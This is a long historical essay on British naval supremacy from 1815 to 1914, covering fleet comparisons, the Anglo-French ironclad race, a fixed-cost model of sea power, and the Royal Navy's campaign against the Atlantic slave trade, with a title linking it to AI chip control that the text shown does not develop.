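# British naval supremacy in the nineteenth century and what it suggests about control of AI chips

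## Britain's position at sea, 1815 to 1914

Britain had the strongest navy in the world from the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 to the outbreak of the First World War in 1914. It owed this position at first to the battle of Trafalgar (1805), where Nelson's fleet beat the combined French and Spanish fleets, and to the peace that the great powers made at Vienna in 1814 and 1815, which left Britain without a serious rival at sea. Historians call this British naval supremacy, meaning that the Royal Navy could defeat any likely opponent, or combination of opponents, at sea. They also call the period the Pax Britannica, or "British peace", although Prussia fought Austria and then France, and Britain fought Russia in the Crimea. Over the same hundred years Britain added about 26 million square kilometres and 400 million people to its empire.

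### What a navy did

In war a navy fought the enemy's fleet, blockaded enemy ports, protected its own side's merchant ships, seized the enemy's, and carried troops overseas and kept them supplied. The capital ship, the largest fighting ship of its day, was built to fight the enemy's fleet. In 1815 it was the ship of the line, a wooden sailing vessel with two or three decks of guns, and by 1914 it was the dreadnought. Capital ships were expensive throughout the period. Greg Kennedy estimates in *Maritime Strength and the British Economy, 1840-1850* (1997) that the hull alone of a 120-gun ship occupied 200 men for a year. Cruisers, which were smaller and more numerous, scouted for the fleet and patrolled the trade routes, and a flotilla of small craft worked close inshore.

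These jobs overlapped more than they would have on land. The naval historian Julian Corbett explained in *Some Principles of Maritime Strategy* (1911) that this was because both sides at sea mostly use the same routes. British ships bound for the Mediterranean, India or America left the Channel and passed Cape Finisterre and Cape St Vincent, and ships from France's Atlantic ports followed almost exactly the same line. A British squadron guarding British merchantmen there was therefore already in position to intercept French trade. A navy could start putting pressure on the enemy's economy on the first day of a war, whereas an army had to win first.

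Command of the sea is the ability to use sea routes for one's own trade and troops while denying them to an enemy. Nobody can occupy the sea and live off it as an army can with a province, so Corbett's *Some Principles of Maritime Strategy* defines command as control of communications rather than possession. Command may cover one strait or a whole ocean, for a month or for a whole war, and even at its fullest it does not prevent every loss. After Admiral Hawke had broken the French fleet at Quiberon Bay in 1759, enemy raiders still took a British transport between Cork and Portsmouth, and a ship of the India trade within sight of the Cornish coast. Corbett thought such losses were compatible with command unless the enemy could do enough damage to affect the outcome of the war.

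A weaker fleet can aim at sea denial, which means preventing an enemy from using a stretch of sea that the fleet cannot freely use itself. Japan came close to this at the start of its war with Russia in 1904, when it began moving troops by sea before making any naval attack. Japan was not sure it could hold the passage, but it was confident that Russia could not hold it either.

For most of the century the Royal Navy had nobody to fight in the open sea. In *The Royal Navy* (1903), William Laird Clowes found no major action there by the British fleet between 1857 and 1900. He found hundreds of small operations instead. Sailors punished a rebellious tribe, protected a consul, or captured a slave ship and freed the people on board. Clowes hoped his history would keep his countrymen determined to have a navy second to none, which makes his remarks about the benefits of this police work less reliable.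 But he also complained that captains sent so many men and guns inland that their ships could neither move nor fight.

Some of the police work did help other nations. A sea lane without pirates is a public good, because it is hard to exclude anyone from it and one ship's use leaves no less for others. A Danish brig benefits as much as a British one. Economists have a broader theory that a dominant state supplies stability and everyone's trade grows. Rahman (2015), at the United States Naval Academy, set out to test this theory with records of where the British, French, American and German navies sent their ships, how large the ships were and how many men they carried.

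The dominant state's position is usually called hegemony, which means that one state is strong enough to set and enforce the main rules in some domain without ruling the other states. Britain's position in the Persian Gulf is a clear example. Arab rulers there signed a British treaty against piracy in 1820 and gave up the right to make war at sea altogether in 1853, but they continued to rule on land.

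### Four phases, and how to count a fleet

The size of Britain's lead depends a good deal on the measure used. Contemporaries counted ships by class, using official statements and handbooks based on them. Encyclopedia Britannica's *Navy and Navies* (1911) singles out two of these handbooks, the *Naval Annual*, which Lord Brassey founded in 1886, and Jane's survey of fighting ships, which began in 1898. Modern scholars tend to compare fleets by tonnage instead. Crisher and Souva's *Power at Sea* adds up the tonnage of every navy's active warships from 1865 to 2011, and *Power at sea 2.0* (2026) extends the series to 2025. Tonnage is harder to manipulate than a list of classes, but it doesn't distinguish obsolete ships from new ones, and the series omits the first fifty years of the period covered here.

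That first part runs from the peace of Vienna to about 1840. Britain had won, and Parliament wanted to save money. By 1837, according to Kennedy, fifty-eight ships of the line lay in reserve in British rivers and creeks. Twenty-five of them could have gone to sea at once, fifteen needed substantial repairs, and eighteen were in utter disrepair. Twenty more ships were manned and ready for service.

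Three years later a survey counted nineteen British ships of 72 guns or more and seventeen French ships of the line, all with at least 82 guns. France was building twenty-six more and Britain seventeen. The survey evidently left out the British reserve, since nineteen is almost exactly the number of ships Britain had kept in commission in 1837. It also appeared while a senior admiral was complaining that the navy had fallen behind. Britain's actual lead was larger than these nearly equal figures suggest, though the ships in reserve were less ready for use.

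Britain's lead in warships did not guarantee that one would be nearby when British merchants needed it. When France blockaded Buenos Aires in 1838, British traders with more than a million pounds tied up in the city had to petition the foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, for protection, and he had to send a stronger force than the one already there.

Steam and iron made Britain nervous for the next forty years, because each new type of ship reduced the value of the older types in which Britain led. In the survey of 1840, France had twenty-five armed steamers to Britain's sixteen and was building thirteen to Britain's seven. This count, too, is narrow, because it includes only steamers that carried a few guns. Kennedy elsewhere credits the Royal Navy with forty-five steam vessels that year, totalling 19,796 tons. By 1850 it had eighty-five, totalling 164,389 tons, so the average steamer had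 grown more than fourfold in a decade. Armour followed around 1860, and gun design stayed unsettled for much longer. Gordon Smith, the modern editor of Clowes, points to 1885, when a British fleet still armed mainly with muzzle-loaders might have had to fight Russians with breech-loaders.

From the 1880s Britain worried about France and Russia together. In 1889 it adopted the two-power standard, which required its fleet to at least equal the next two largest combined. France and Russia became allies in 1894. The century's best comparison of the fleets comes from Brassey's annual of 1893, preserved in *Naval Strength of England, France, and Russia, Ships Built and Building* at NZETC, a New Zealand library of digitised texts. Brassey counted ships under construction as well as finished ones. In the table below, the last column combines France and Russia, and the bottom row totals his three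 classes of armoured and protected cruisers.

| Ships built and building, 1893 (tons) | Britain | France | Russia | France and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-class battleships | 35 (367,300) | 16 (175,648) | 11 (111,857) | 27 (287,505) |
| Second-class battleships | 13 (89,000) | 14 (105,694) | 4 (21,172) | 18 (126,866) |
| Coast defence ships | 12 (47,720) | 20 (66,947) | 28 (69,626) | 48 (136,573) |
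| Cruisers | 83 (418,411) | 40 (168,187) | 12 (74,446) | 52 (242,633) |

Britain led by 35 to 27 in the top row of the table, a figure that could be used to reassure the public. Adding the second-class battleships cut the lead to 48 against 45, and adding the coast defence ships as well turned it into a deficit of 60 against 93. Anyone who wanted a larger budget could cite either of these totals. The top row is the better guide to a battle on the high seas, since coast defence ships were not meant to go there, but a British admiral ordered to attack the French or Russian coast would have had to take the deficit seriously. The cruiser figures show that Britain was buying ships to protect trade and its rivals were not.

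In the last phase, Kaiser Wilhelm II and his naval secretary, Admiral Tirpitz, persuaded the German parliament to fund a large fleet through a series of Navy Laws, beginning in 1898. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, whose armament made every other battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany launched its first ship of the type, *Nassau*, in 1908. When the two countries went to war in August 1914, Britain had twenty dreadnought battleships in service and Germany had thirteen, not counting battlecruisers, which were faster and more lightly armoured.

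France was a serious rival to Britain at sea for much of the century after Trafalgar, at least in the view of British planners, but no rival got ahead and stayed there. The Churchill Archives Centre's teaching material on the naval race oversimplifies when it describes a British navy with no serious rival in Europe or America throughout that century.

### A lead in a bundle of things

Britain arguably controlled a key technology in the nineteenth century, in the sense that it led in the mostly mundane things a navy needs to operate far from home for years at a time. Its control did not rest on a device that other powers lacked. France was ahead in armed steamers in 1840, and Russia was ahead in breech-loading guns in 1885. All the industrial powers helped develop the warship, and British yards built warships for foreign navies.

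Wooden warships lasted only if their timber had dried for years beforehand, and in 1848 the royal dockyards held some 60,000 loads of seasoned timber. The Secretary to the Admiralty, H. G. Ward, asked the House of Commons what private merchant could afford to keep such a stock on the chance of a government contract. A smaller navy might have struggled to afford it too.

Steam limited a ship's range to the coal it could carry, whereas a sailing ship could stay at sea as long as its food and water lasted. To operate off China or southern Africa, a navy now needed a string of ports with good steam coal, often Welsh, and with docks and workshops to keep engines running. The new steam yard at Keyham, near Plymouth, covered 72 acres and cost £1.5 million, about twice the estimate.

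Overseas, the location of Britain's bases mattered most. Corbett lists Gibraltar, Suez, the Cape and Singapore among the areas where trade routes converge, and Britain had forces at all four from 1882, when its troops occupied Egypt. Each was a chokepoint, meaning a place, product or service that many depend on and few control, so that those few can cut off access. A French steamer bound for Indochina through Suez passed British guns, even if Britain did not intend to use them.

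Britain's supremacy at sea also included services that foreigners benefited from and came to depend on. The Admiralty charted foreign coasts as well as British ones and sold the charts to any ship's master who wanted them. By 1902 a British network of telegraph cables connected the empire, and shipowners of many nations insured their vessels in London.

The merchant fleet, which supplied trained seamen, grew from 21,670 vessels in 1839 to 25,984 in 1850, according to Kennedy, and its tonnage rose by nearly two-fifths. From 1839 the Admiralty also used mail contracts to subsidise private steamers that might be useful in a war, which let it watch others try new engines before it bought any.

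Britain's navy was the strongest in the world and cost about £7 million a year in the 1840s. That was roughly one and a half per cent of gross national income, which was £452 million in 1841.

Kennedy argues that these parts strengthened one another. Trade paid for the navy and trained its recruits, the navy made trade safe, and naval orders kept whole towns in work. The first two links are persuasive. The third is weaker, because he treats naval spending as a gain to the economy without asking what the same money and men would otherwise have produced. Two of his supporting figures are also ten times too high. He puts spending on new wooden merchant ships between 1839 and 1850 at £148,980,000, but his own tonnage multiplied by his own price of £10 a ton comes to £14,898,000, and his figure for iron steamers contains the same error. Merchant shipbuilding was a substantial industry, but much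 smaller than his figures imply. These errors don't undermine his broader argument, which depends more on how the parts fitted together than on the size of any one of them.

Britain's position was also hard to copy. France sometimes matched Britain's ships in a given year, but it would have needed ships, coaling ports, merchant seamen and credit all at once to match Britain's overall position. It would also have had to keep paying for an army fit to face its neighbours on land. Britain's control was still fairly loose, since it could not stop France from building a battleship.

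Britain's century-long lead at sea raises the questions of how Britain kept it, what Britain could do with it, and why other states tolerated it. The last is puzzling because a European state that grew too strong on land could expect others to balance against it. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that argues for military restraint, distinguishes internal balancing, in which states build up their own arms, from external balancing, in which they form alliances. Napoleon faced one coalition after another. Britain after 1815 faced German shipbuilding, a clear case of internal balancing, but no lasting coalition of great powers formed to break its hold on the sea.

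Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, find that this was the normal pattern. Over five centuries, states often formed balancing coalitions against a dominant power within Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. When naval power was more concentrated, they allied with the leader more often than against it. Levy and Thompson plausibly suggest that sea powers frighten other great powers less because they want access to markets more than they want those powers' territory. But there were only a handful of leading sea powers in those five centuries, and Britain was the leader for much of that time, so its record from 1815 to 1914 is part of the evidence for the pattern, not an independent test of it.

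## The ironclad race with France and the industrial base of the fleet

France gave Britain's naval lead its most serious test of the mid-century between 1858 and 1865, when it built a fleet of ironclads, steam warships with iron armour. Emperor Napoleon III wanted to change Europe's borders and needed British support. Lambert (1998), in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, argues that Napoleon built the ships to pressure British ministers into cooperating, not to prepare for war, although many people in Britain feared an invasion in 1859. The two navies never fought. Britain started late but overtook France through its shipyards, gun trials and tax receipts.

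### Gloire and Warrior

The first armoured ships to see action were floating batteries, slow gun platforms that France built during the Crimean War. In October 1855 three of them helped bombard a Russian fort at Kinburn, on the Black Sea. Russian shells hit their four-inch plates many times and did little damage. A wooden fleet took a great risk when it fought a strong fort, but armoured steamers could come in close and stay there. Dockyards that relied on forts for protection, such as Portsmouth, now looked exposed.

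In March 1858 France ordered the first seagoing ironclads. The naval architect Dupuy de Lôme designed the *Gloire*, which was in effect a wooden steam battleship with a single gun deck and four and a half inches of iron plate from bow to stern. It carried 36 guns and could make about 13 knots. French dockyards already had most of what they needed to build such a ship.

The British Admiralty had a design for a wooden-hulled ironclad ready that same month but chose not to build it. Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for the design of British warships, later explained that Britain had the largest navy and so had the most to lose from an expensive new type of ship. He said it should wait until a foreign power forced the change, then respond at once. *The Great Race* (Breemer, 2011) quotes a shorter version of the same rule, "to follow and overtake rather than to initiate".

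Britain ordered the *Warrior* in May 1859. At over 9,000 tons it was nearly twice the size of the *Gloire*, and its hull was iron throughout. Its armour was as thick as the French ship's but covered only 56 per cent of the hull, because the designers feared that more armour would make the ship unstable. Breemer thinks the fear was unfounded. Lord Palmerston, by now prime minister, believed that the unarmoured bow and stern made the *Warrior* the weaker of the two ships. Walker wanted speed above all, so that a captain could choose the range to fight at.

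Wooden hulls were easy to build and used up timber the dockyards already owned, but they rotted quickly behind iron plates and could not carry as much weight as iron ones. Iron hulls lasted and could be built larger than timber allowed. But weed and shellfish grew on them so fast that they needed constant docking, which was a nuisance for a navy with squadrons in China and South America.

The *Gloire* entered service in August 1860 and the *Warrior* in October 1861. Each took about 29 months from when its keel was laid, so France was fourteen months ahead only because it had started fourteen months earlier. Britain then ordered about four ironclads a year, which according to Lambert cost roughly £1 million a year, or £250,000 each. Four wooden battleships had cost at least £600,000.

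### Counting ironclads

Lambert lists the date on which each ironclad entered service. Adding up his dates gives the following totals for the end of each year.

| Ironclads in service at year's end | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 1 | 0 |
| 1861 | 1 | 1 |
| 1862 | 6 | 4 |
| 1863 | 6 | 5 |
| 1864 | 6 | 9 |
| 1865 | 11 | 10 |
| 1866 | 12 | 16 |
| 1867 | 16 | 19 |
| 1868 | 16 | 24 |

The British column includes two coastal turret ships, and both columns leave out floating batteries and some small ironclads. StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870*, a popular account that gives no sources, puts Britain much further ahead, by 11 to 5 in 1864 and by 15 to 9 in 1865, probably because it counts some of the small British vessels.

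Lambert's claim that Britain had recovered undisputed superiority at sea by 1864 is more convincing if it refers to the quality of ships. British ironclads were mostly larger than French ones, and by then they had better guns and armour plate. The claim is hard to accept for numbers because, by Lambert's own dates, France drew level again in 1865 and Britain pulled clear only in 1866.

The table also does not show Britain's worst moment, a few weeks from late August 1862 when France had six ironclads in service and Britain had two. Palmerston had persuaded Parliament to pay for new forts around the dockyards. Lambert argues that these neutralised the French threat, though he notes that little of the work was finished by the time Palmerston died in 1865. In 1862, then, Britain depended on its large wooden fleet and on Napoleon's reluctance to fight. Napoleon had reason to avoid a war with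 Britain, because the German powers could have taken advantage of it. *Policy Pitfalls of Great Britain's Early Ironclads* quotes the historian Paul Kennedy, who thought that the European nations' dislike of war mattered as much to British success in this period as naval supremacy did.

### Yards, iron and engines

After the *Gloire*'s trials in 1860, Dupuy de Lôme proposed forty ironclads and twenty floating batteries. That November, France ordered ten ironclads and nine batteries, which Lambert considers the most French resources could handle. According to Breemer, Dupuy de Lôme had wanted his next ten ironclads finished within eighteen months. The first entered service after more than four years and the last after nearly seven.

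Britain's quickest reply was to convert unfinished wooden ships into ironclads. In 1861 the royal dockyards had nine wooden battleships on the slipways, with seasoned timbers and, in most cases, engines. In May and June the Admiralty ordered the dockyards to convert five of them. The first, the *Royal Oak*, was complete in May 1863. France had ordered the ten ships it was meant to match six months before the British conversions, but completed the first of them nearly two years after the *Royal Oak*. Lambert concludes that Britain could have outbuilt France at any time.

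Private yards gave Britain room to expand. Lord Clarence Paget, who spoke for the Admiralty in the House of Commons, wrote in December 1860 that iron ships could be built "in almost any numbers in our mercantile yards". The government dockyards needed a great deal of new plant to build them. British shipowners had been buying iron steamers for years, so the builders, engine works and skilled men were already there, and the state did not have to pay for them between naval orders. John Laird's yard at Birkenhead built the *Agincourt*, one of three huge iron ships that the Admiralty ordered in September 1861. France did not complete a ship as large for another decade.

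The first of those three ships took nearly six years from order to completion and the other two just over seven, so private yards were not always fast. According to Lambert, the *Agincourt* took so long because the French challenge had collapsed and nobody was in a hurry.

Breemer doubts some historians' claim that France built wooden hulls because it was short of iron. France produced 872,000 metric tons of pig iron in 1858, and an iron-hulled *Gloire* would have needed about 2,000. He suggests instead that Dupuy de Lôme wanted to try several methods before settling on one. Britain made more than four times as much pig iron as France, about 3.5 million tons, but the total probably mattered less than what British firms could do with it. One of the first four French ironclads had an iron hull, and so did one of the next ten, which suggests that France could build in iron but struggled to do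 so in quantity. British armour plate was also at least 25 per cent stronger than French plate.

### Paying for it

Naval spending rose from £8.2 million in 1859 to £13.3 million in 1861, then fell to £10.9 million by 1865. Over those seven years the navy accounted for 16 per cent of government spending, compared with about 10 per cent between 1815 and 1850. Naval spending in 1861 was perhaps around 2 per cent of national income. It would have been just under 3 per cent of national income in 1841, but the economy had grown a good deal since then.

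William Gladstone, the chancellor of the exchequer, covered much of the increase with income tax. In 1859 he raised it from five pence in the pound to nine, or from about 2 per cent to just under 4 per cent, and in 1860 he added another penny. He hoped voters who felt the cost would turn against the spending, but they didn't. He removed the extra penny in 1861.

Britain could also borrow. Palmerston paid for the forts with terminable annuities, loans repaid in instalments over a fixed number of years, and he wanted to pay for ironclads the same way. In July 1861 the Admiralty asked for £750,000 for eleven ships that financial year, but Paget expected it to spend only £200,000 of this by the end of the year. The budget surplus could cover that, so the cabinet dropped the ironclad loan. Britain had credit in reserve but did not need it to win this race.

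The ironclads cost £1 million a year, about a tenth of naval spending, and much of that would otherwise have gone on wooden battleships. Britain spent more on keeping tens of thousands of sailors in service, many of them off China, Japan, Africa and North America. Gladstone wanted to save money by bringing ships home. Palmerston refused, because he wanted security in Europe so that Britain could remain active elsewhere.

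Napoleon had less freedom to spend. He funded the ten ships of 1860 with a special credit of 100 million francs, about £4 million. His government had been raising such sums without asking parliament, but it gave up that practice in December 1861 as part of a broader loosening of the regime. Lambert treats this as the effective end of the race. Because the yards were also short of money, the slow French building after 1861 is weaker evidence about French industry than it looks.

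Britain's industrial lead shrank over the next forty years. By 1900 the United States and Germany each made more steel than Britain. The lead lasted longer in shipbuilding, where British yards still launched more than half of the world's new merchant tonnage. But rivals that made their own steel, guns and engines could add shipyards if their governments paid for them, which several were willing to do.

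### A model with a fixed cost

In *Sea Power*, Koyama, Rahman and Sng (2021) present a formal model in which sea power is more concentrated than land power, moves in cycles and goes through periods of intense arms competition. They attribute all three features to the high fixed costs of naval warfare and its heavy use of capital. A state has to pay fixed costs, such as those of dry docks, armour mills and gun foundries, before it has a single ship, however many it goes on to build.

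An example with invented numbers shows why a fixed cost concentrates power. Suppose state A has sea trade worth 60 and state B has sea trade worth 30. Each chooses how much to spend on ships, and each keeps a fraction of its trade equal to its share of their combined spending. If ships are the only cost, A settles on spending 13.3 and B on 6.7. A keeps 40 of its trade and B keeps 10. After paying for its ships, B is 3.3 better off than without a navy, so both states have one.

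If each must also pay a fixed cost of 5, B would end up 1.7 worse off than with no navy, so it stays out. A can then spend a little less on ships, since about 10.5 is enough to make entry unprofitable for B. A therefore has the only fleet, even though its trade is only twice as valuable as B's.

If B can enter for a fixed cost of 2, building a navy is worthwhile for B again. A goes back to spending 13.3, and B comes out 1.3 ahead. The *Gloire* was roughly this kind of cheap entry, because it used dockyards and timber that France already had. Keeping up with Britain after 1861 would have taken iron yards, stronger plate and heavier guns, which looks more like the fixed cost of 5.

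The arms competition comes from a different kind of cost in the earlier version of the model. Koyama, Rahman and Sng (2017), in a draft of *Sea Power*, assume no fixed cost. A navy of size *N* costs *N* to the power β, where β is greater than 1, so each addition to the fleet costs more than the last. New technology raises β. In the simplest case, where defeat at sea would hurt both states' trade in the same way, the two navies settle at this ratio:

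*N*₁ / *N*₂ = (*T*₁ / *T*₂)^(1/β)

*T* is the value of each state's sea trade. If the leader's trade is worth four times its rival's, the leader's navy is twice as large when β is 2 but only 1.4 times as large when β is 4, because rising costs restrain the larger fleet more and the rival narrows the gap. The draft adds that if an all-out war for command of the sea is likely enough, the weaker state gives up instead.

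More expensive ships can therefore help or hurt the leader. A higher fixed cost helps by driving the weaker state out, while a steeper cost for each additional ship holds the leader back. The second case describes Britain in 1861 poorly if Paget was right that private yards could build iron ships in almost any number.

In a draft paper, Koyama and colleagues tested their ideas on over two dozen navies, using Brassey's annuals for 1886 to 1913, which list each ship's displacement, engine power, speed and guns. They found that tonnage became less concentrated among the six largest navies. British building also seemed to prompt other navies to build. An extra 100 tons of new British warships was associated with about 11 extra tons in the average foreign navy, but this effect disappeared when they measured new ships by horsepower instead. They also found no sign that Britain responded to its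 rivals, which is hard to reconcile with the two-power standard. They called the analysis highly preliminary, and the fall in concentration is its safest finding.

### Who gains when ships become obsolete

The French artillery officer Henri-Joseph Paixhans argued in 1822 that France should want warship design to change, because Britain would have the advantage as long as strength at sea depended on numbers. He proposed small armoured steamers with guns that fired explosive shells. They would be cheaper than ships of the line and would need fewer experienced sailors, of whom Britain had far more. He expected the British to copy the idea but thought France would still gain.

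The fleet numbers partly support him. By StrategyPage's figures, Britain had about 70 sailing ships of the line in the mid-1850s to France's 35. In 1860 it led by only 58 to 49 in ships of the line with steam engines and screw propellers. Lambert also describes France as nearly equal in this type. France then led for a while in ironclads. Britain lost a large part of its accumulated advantage each time the type of ship changed.

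But the ironclad also made France's 49 wooden steam battleships obsolete. Breemer reports that in 1858 France held more than 133,000 loads of shipbuilding timber to Britain's 70,000, so iron hulls also made Britain's weakness in timber matter less. And Paixhans was wrong about the economics, since steam warships cost more than ships of the line and needed skilled crews even more.

Guns also kept improving. In late 1862 the engineer Joseph Whitworth fired a shot through a target built like the *Warrior*'s side, showing that armour no longer guaranteed safety. By the end of 1863 it was clear that the guns on French ironclads could do little against British armour, whereas a new British six-ton gun could pierce any French plate. Better guns had therefore outclassed the ten French ships of 1860 before any of them entered service. France had paid for one new generation of warships and could not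 easily pay for another. Britain had let France go first, learned from attachés' reports and French drawings, and still had the money and shipyards to build the next generation.

Britain's policy of waiting worked because Britain could catch up before a rival took advantage of being ahead. That became less certain as other countries industrialised. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany had the steel, guns and yards to build similar ships.

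## The campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, 1807 to 1867

The Royal Navy's longest police operation followed from an Act of 1807 that banned British subjects from trading in slaves. It lasted until 1867, when Cuba, the last large buyer, closed its market. Britain had been the leading carrier before the Act. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that Britain carried 52 per cent of the people shipped across the Atlantic as slaves between 1791 and 1805. Parliament could take British ships out of the trade, but it could not stop Spanish, Portuguese or French ships from replacing them, because the Royal Navy, though the strongest in the world, had no legal right to stop foreign merchant ships in peacetime.

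### Treaties and courts

When Britain was at war, it had belligerent rights, the legal powers to stop, search and seize ships and cargoes, including those of neutrals. In 1808 a British warship used these rights to search the *Amedie*, an American ship, and found slaves on board. In the case that followed, which the legal scholar Jenny Martinez describes in Boston Review, the appeal court held that slave trading was so contrary to natural justice that it would presume the trade illegal unless the ship's own country allowed it. The United States had just banned it. By 1815 British courts had condemned dozens of foreign slave ships on this reasoning.

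Britain lost its wartime right to stop foreign slave ships when peace came in 1815. In 1817 Sir William Scott, ruling on the seizure of a French ship called *Le Louis*, said that no government could free Africa by "trampling on the independence of other states in Europe". Britain therefore needed each country to grant it a right of search, which would let British warships stop and inspect that country's merchant ships. The great powers had condemned the slave trade at Vienna in 1815 but had set no date for ending it. From 1817 Britain used cash, threats and persuasion to get search treaties from Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands. In 1826 it required Brazil to promise to ban the trade in return for recognition of Brazilian independence.

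In a typical capture, a British cruiser off West Africa stopped a Spanish ship and found captives on board. The cruiser's captain put some of his sailors on the ship and sent it to Freetown, in the British colony of Sierra Leone, where a court of mixed commission sat. One judge was British and the other Spanish. If they disagreed, they drew lots to choose a British or a Spanish arbitrator, who settled the case. If the court condemned the ship, it freed the captives and sold the ship at auction, and the two governments and the British crew shared the money. The court could not punish the slavers, whom only Spain could try.

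Havana, Rio de Janeiro and several other ports had similar courts, but the court at Freetown heard most of the cases. Foreign governments were slow to replace judges who died, so for long stretches the courts were international only in name.

Captives could die because of a dispute over a ship's nationality. In 1834 a lieutenant, Joseph Denman, took charge of a captured slaver, the *Maria da Gloria*. The court at Rio decided the ship was Portuguese rather than Brazilian and declined to hear the case. Denman had to sail back across the Atlantic to Sierra Leone with about 400 captives, and 78 of them died on the way.

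The treaties also had gaps. Portugal kept its slave trade south of the equator legal until 1830, which protected much of the trade to Brazil. The early treaties allowed a court to condemn a ship only if it had slaves on board, so a slaver waiting empty off the coast could not be condemned. Britain answered with equipment clauses, which let courts condemn a ship for carrying slaving equipment, such as shackles or far more water casks than its crew needed. Spain accepted such terms in 1835. Even then, a slaver could switch to the flag of a country that had not agreed to searches.

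The West Africa Squadron was small for its job. It had 2,000 miles of coast to patrol, with six ships in 1818 and 27 in 1848 (Wills 2012, *The Royal Navy and the suppression of the Atlantic slave trade*). The Admiralty nearly always sent its smallest warships.

### The Acts of 1839 and 1845

By the end of the 1830s Palmerston, the foreign secretary, had given up waiting for Portugal to agree to better terms. He told the navy to seize slave ships under the Portuguese flag, then realised that the owners could sue naval officers, and asked Parliament for an Act to protect them. The Duke of Wellington objected that searches without a treaty were illegal in peacetime and could provoke a general war. The House of Lords rejected the measure at first but passed it later in 1839. The Act covered ships equipped for slaving as well as ships carrying slaves, and British courts heard the cases. Portugal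 protested, but in 1842 it signed a treaty with fewer loopholes.

In 1840 Denman, now a captain, went further. He blockaded the slave market at Gallinas, near Sierra Leone, freed 800 people and destroyed eight barracoons, the sheds where dealers held their captives. In 1842 the government's lawyers withdrew their support for such raids, and one of the dealers sued Denman for his losses. Sullivan's *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade* dates Denman's victory in court to 1848. Until then the case made other officers cautious, according to *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), an article on the campaign against the trade to Brazil.

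Brazil ended its search agreement with Britain in 1845. Lord Aberdeen, who had replaced Palmerston and disliked his methods, found another legal basis for seizing Brazilian slave ships. In the treaty of 1826 Brazil had agreed to treat slave trading by its subjects as piracy, and any country's navy could seize a pirate. The argument was shaky, because Brazil had never made slave trading piracy in its own law. Aberdeen had been confident that the government's lawyers would give "such an opinion as we desire". They did, but they lost confidence in it after Parliament had passed an Act based on it.

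### The right of search and the stronger navies

Portugal and Brazil could not fight the Royal Navy. France and the United States could at least have made a war expensive, and Britain treated them more carefully.

France agreed to mutual searches with Britain in 1831, on condition that French courts tried French ships. In 1840 the two governments quarrelled over Egypt, and in 1841 the French public turned against the British boarding parties. French newspapers regularly attacked Britain's motives, and in 1845 several warned that Britain would stir up slave revolts in French colonies if war came. Britain agreed that year to suspend the searches.

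The United States banned slave imports in 1808 but refused to let foreigners search its ships, so slavers of many nations flew the American flag. In 1841 Britain claimed a narrower "right of visit", which meant boarding a ship only to check that it was really American. It backed down after a fierce American reaction. The United States agreed in 1842 to keep its own squadron off Africa, but its enforcement was weak. Britain tried again in Cuban waters in 1858 and gave way again. Abraham Lincoln's government signed a treaty for mutual searches only in 1862, during the American Civil War.

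Many French and American observers believed that Britain was using the slave trade as a cover for control of the seas. Britain offered other navies the same right to search British ships, but it supplied nearly all the patrols, so the searches would mostly have been carried out by British officers on foreign ships. William Hutt, a free-trade member of Parliament, asked the Commons in 1845 how Britons would feel if foreigners treated British smugglers this way, with their ships "chased, burnt, sunk, or run ashore by American or Russian ships of war".

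The suspicion was probably wrong about Britain's motive, though reasonable about the effect. Kaufmann and Pape point out that the new British bases in West Africa were thousands of miles from the main trade routes and had almost no use except against slavers. They also argue that the quarrel with France pushed Britain towards Russia, which made the tsar overconfident and contributed to the Crimean War. That argument depends on too many steps to be very convincing, particularly since relations with France had already soured over Egypt.

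### Brazil in 1850

Brazil's 1831 ban on slave imports had little effect. Demand grew further after 1846, when Britain stopped charging higher duties on foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves. By the late 1840s more than 78,000 captives a year were leaving Africa.

The end of a British blockade of Buenos Aires freed warships in 1849, and Palmerston, back at the Foreign Office, sent them to the Brazilian coast. He had a well-placed informant in Brazil and used secret funds to bribe politicians there. By June 1850 British warships were entering Brazilian harbours to seize and burn slave ships, and at Paranaguá one exchanged fire with a fort. On 8 July most of the Chamber of Deputies favoured strong resistance. Three days later the emperor and his Council of State decided to end the trade. They feared that a conflict with Britain would stop Brazil's commerce, cut its revenue and encourage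 its slaves to revolt, when they also expected to fight Argentina. The foreign minister, Paulino, told the deputies that every other civilised country had turned against the trade and asked, "can we resist the torrent?" Brazil passed a new ban in September and enforced it, and by 1853 slave imports had practically stopped.

The historian Niall Ferguson has written that the British "simply sent a gunboat". *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* disputes this account, which leaves out what had changed in Brazil since 1831. Provincial revolts had kept the government weak in the 1830s, but by 1850 it could enforce a law against powerful people. Many planters had also fallen into debt to the Portuguese dealers who sold them slaves, and they could still buy slaves from other parts of Brazil. The British fleet could not have policed every Brazilian beach for decades. But the Brazilian government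 had close ties to the planters and had publicly defended slavery, so it had little reason to act in 1850 without British pressure. That pressure therefore mostly explains the timing of the ban, but the ban succeeded mainly because of conditions in Brazil.

### How much of the trade the navy stopped

*The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century* (Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues, 2014) provides the best count. It estimates that about 9,000 voyages carried slaves from Africa to the Americas, or tried to, after 1807. Naval patrols, chiefly British, detained fewer than a quarter of these ships. Officials took custody of about 181,000 people from slave ships and coastal slave pens, while 2.8 million landed in the Americas as slaves. The patrols and raids therefore diverted about 6 per cent of the people the traders carried off.

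The share of people is much lower than the share of ships because only about one in three intercepted ships had captives on board. Seizing an empty ship may have saved the people it would have carried, or the dealer may have put them on another ship. The 6 per cent also includes years when the navy could not lawfully stop much of the trade, since imports were legal in Cuba until 1820 and in Brazil until 1830. Leaving out the legal trade would roughly double the share, but it would still mean nearly nine in ten captives got past the patrols.

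Kaufmann and Pape, by contrast, credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 per cent of the trade. Their figure divides up the credit for ending the trade permanently, while the lower figure counts the people whom the patrols took from slave ships over six decades. They credit Britain with the Brazilian and Cuban bans because both followed British coercion, and they attribute the rest to France and the United States, which stopped importing slaves by their own decision.

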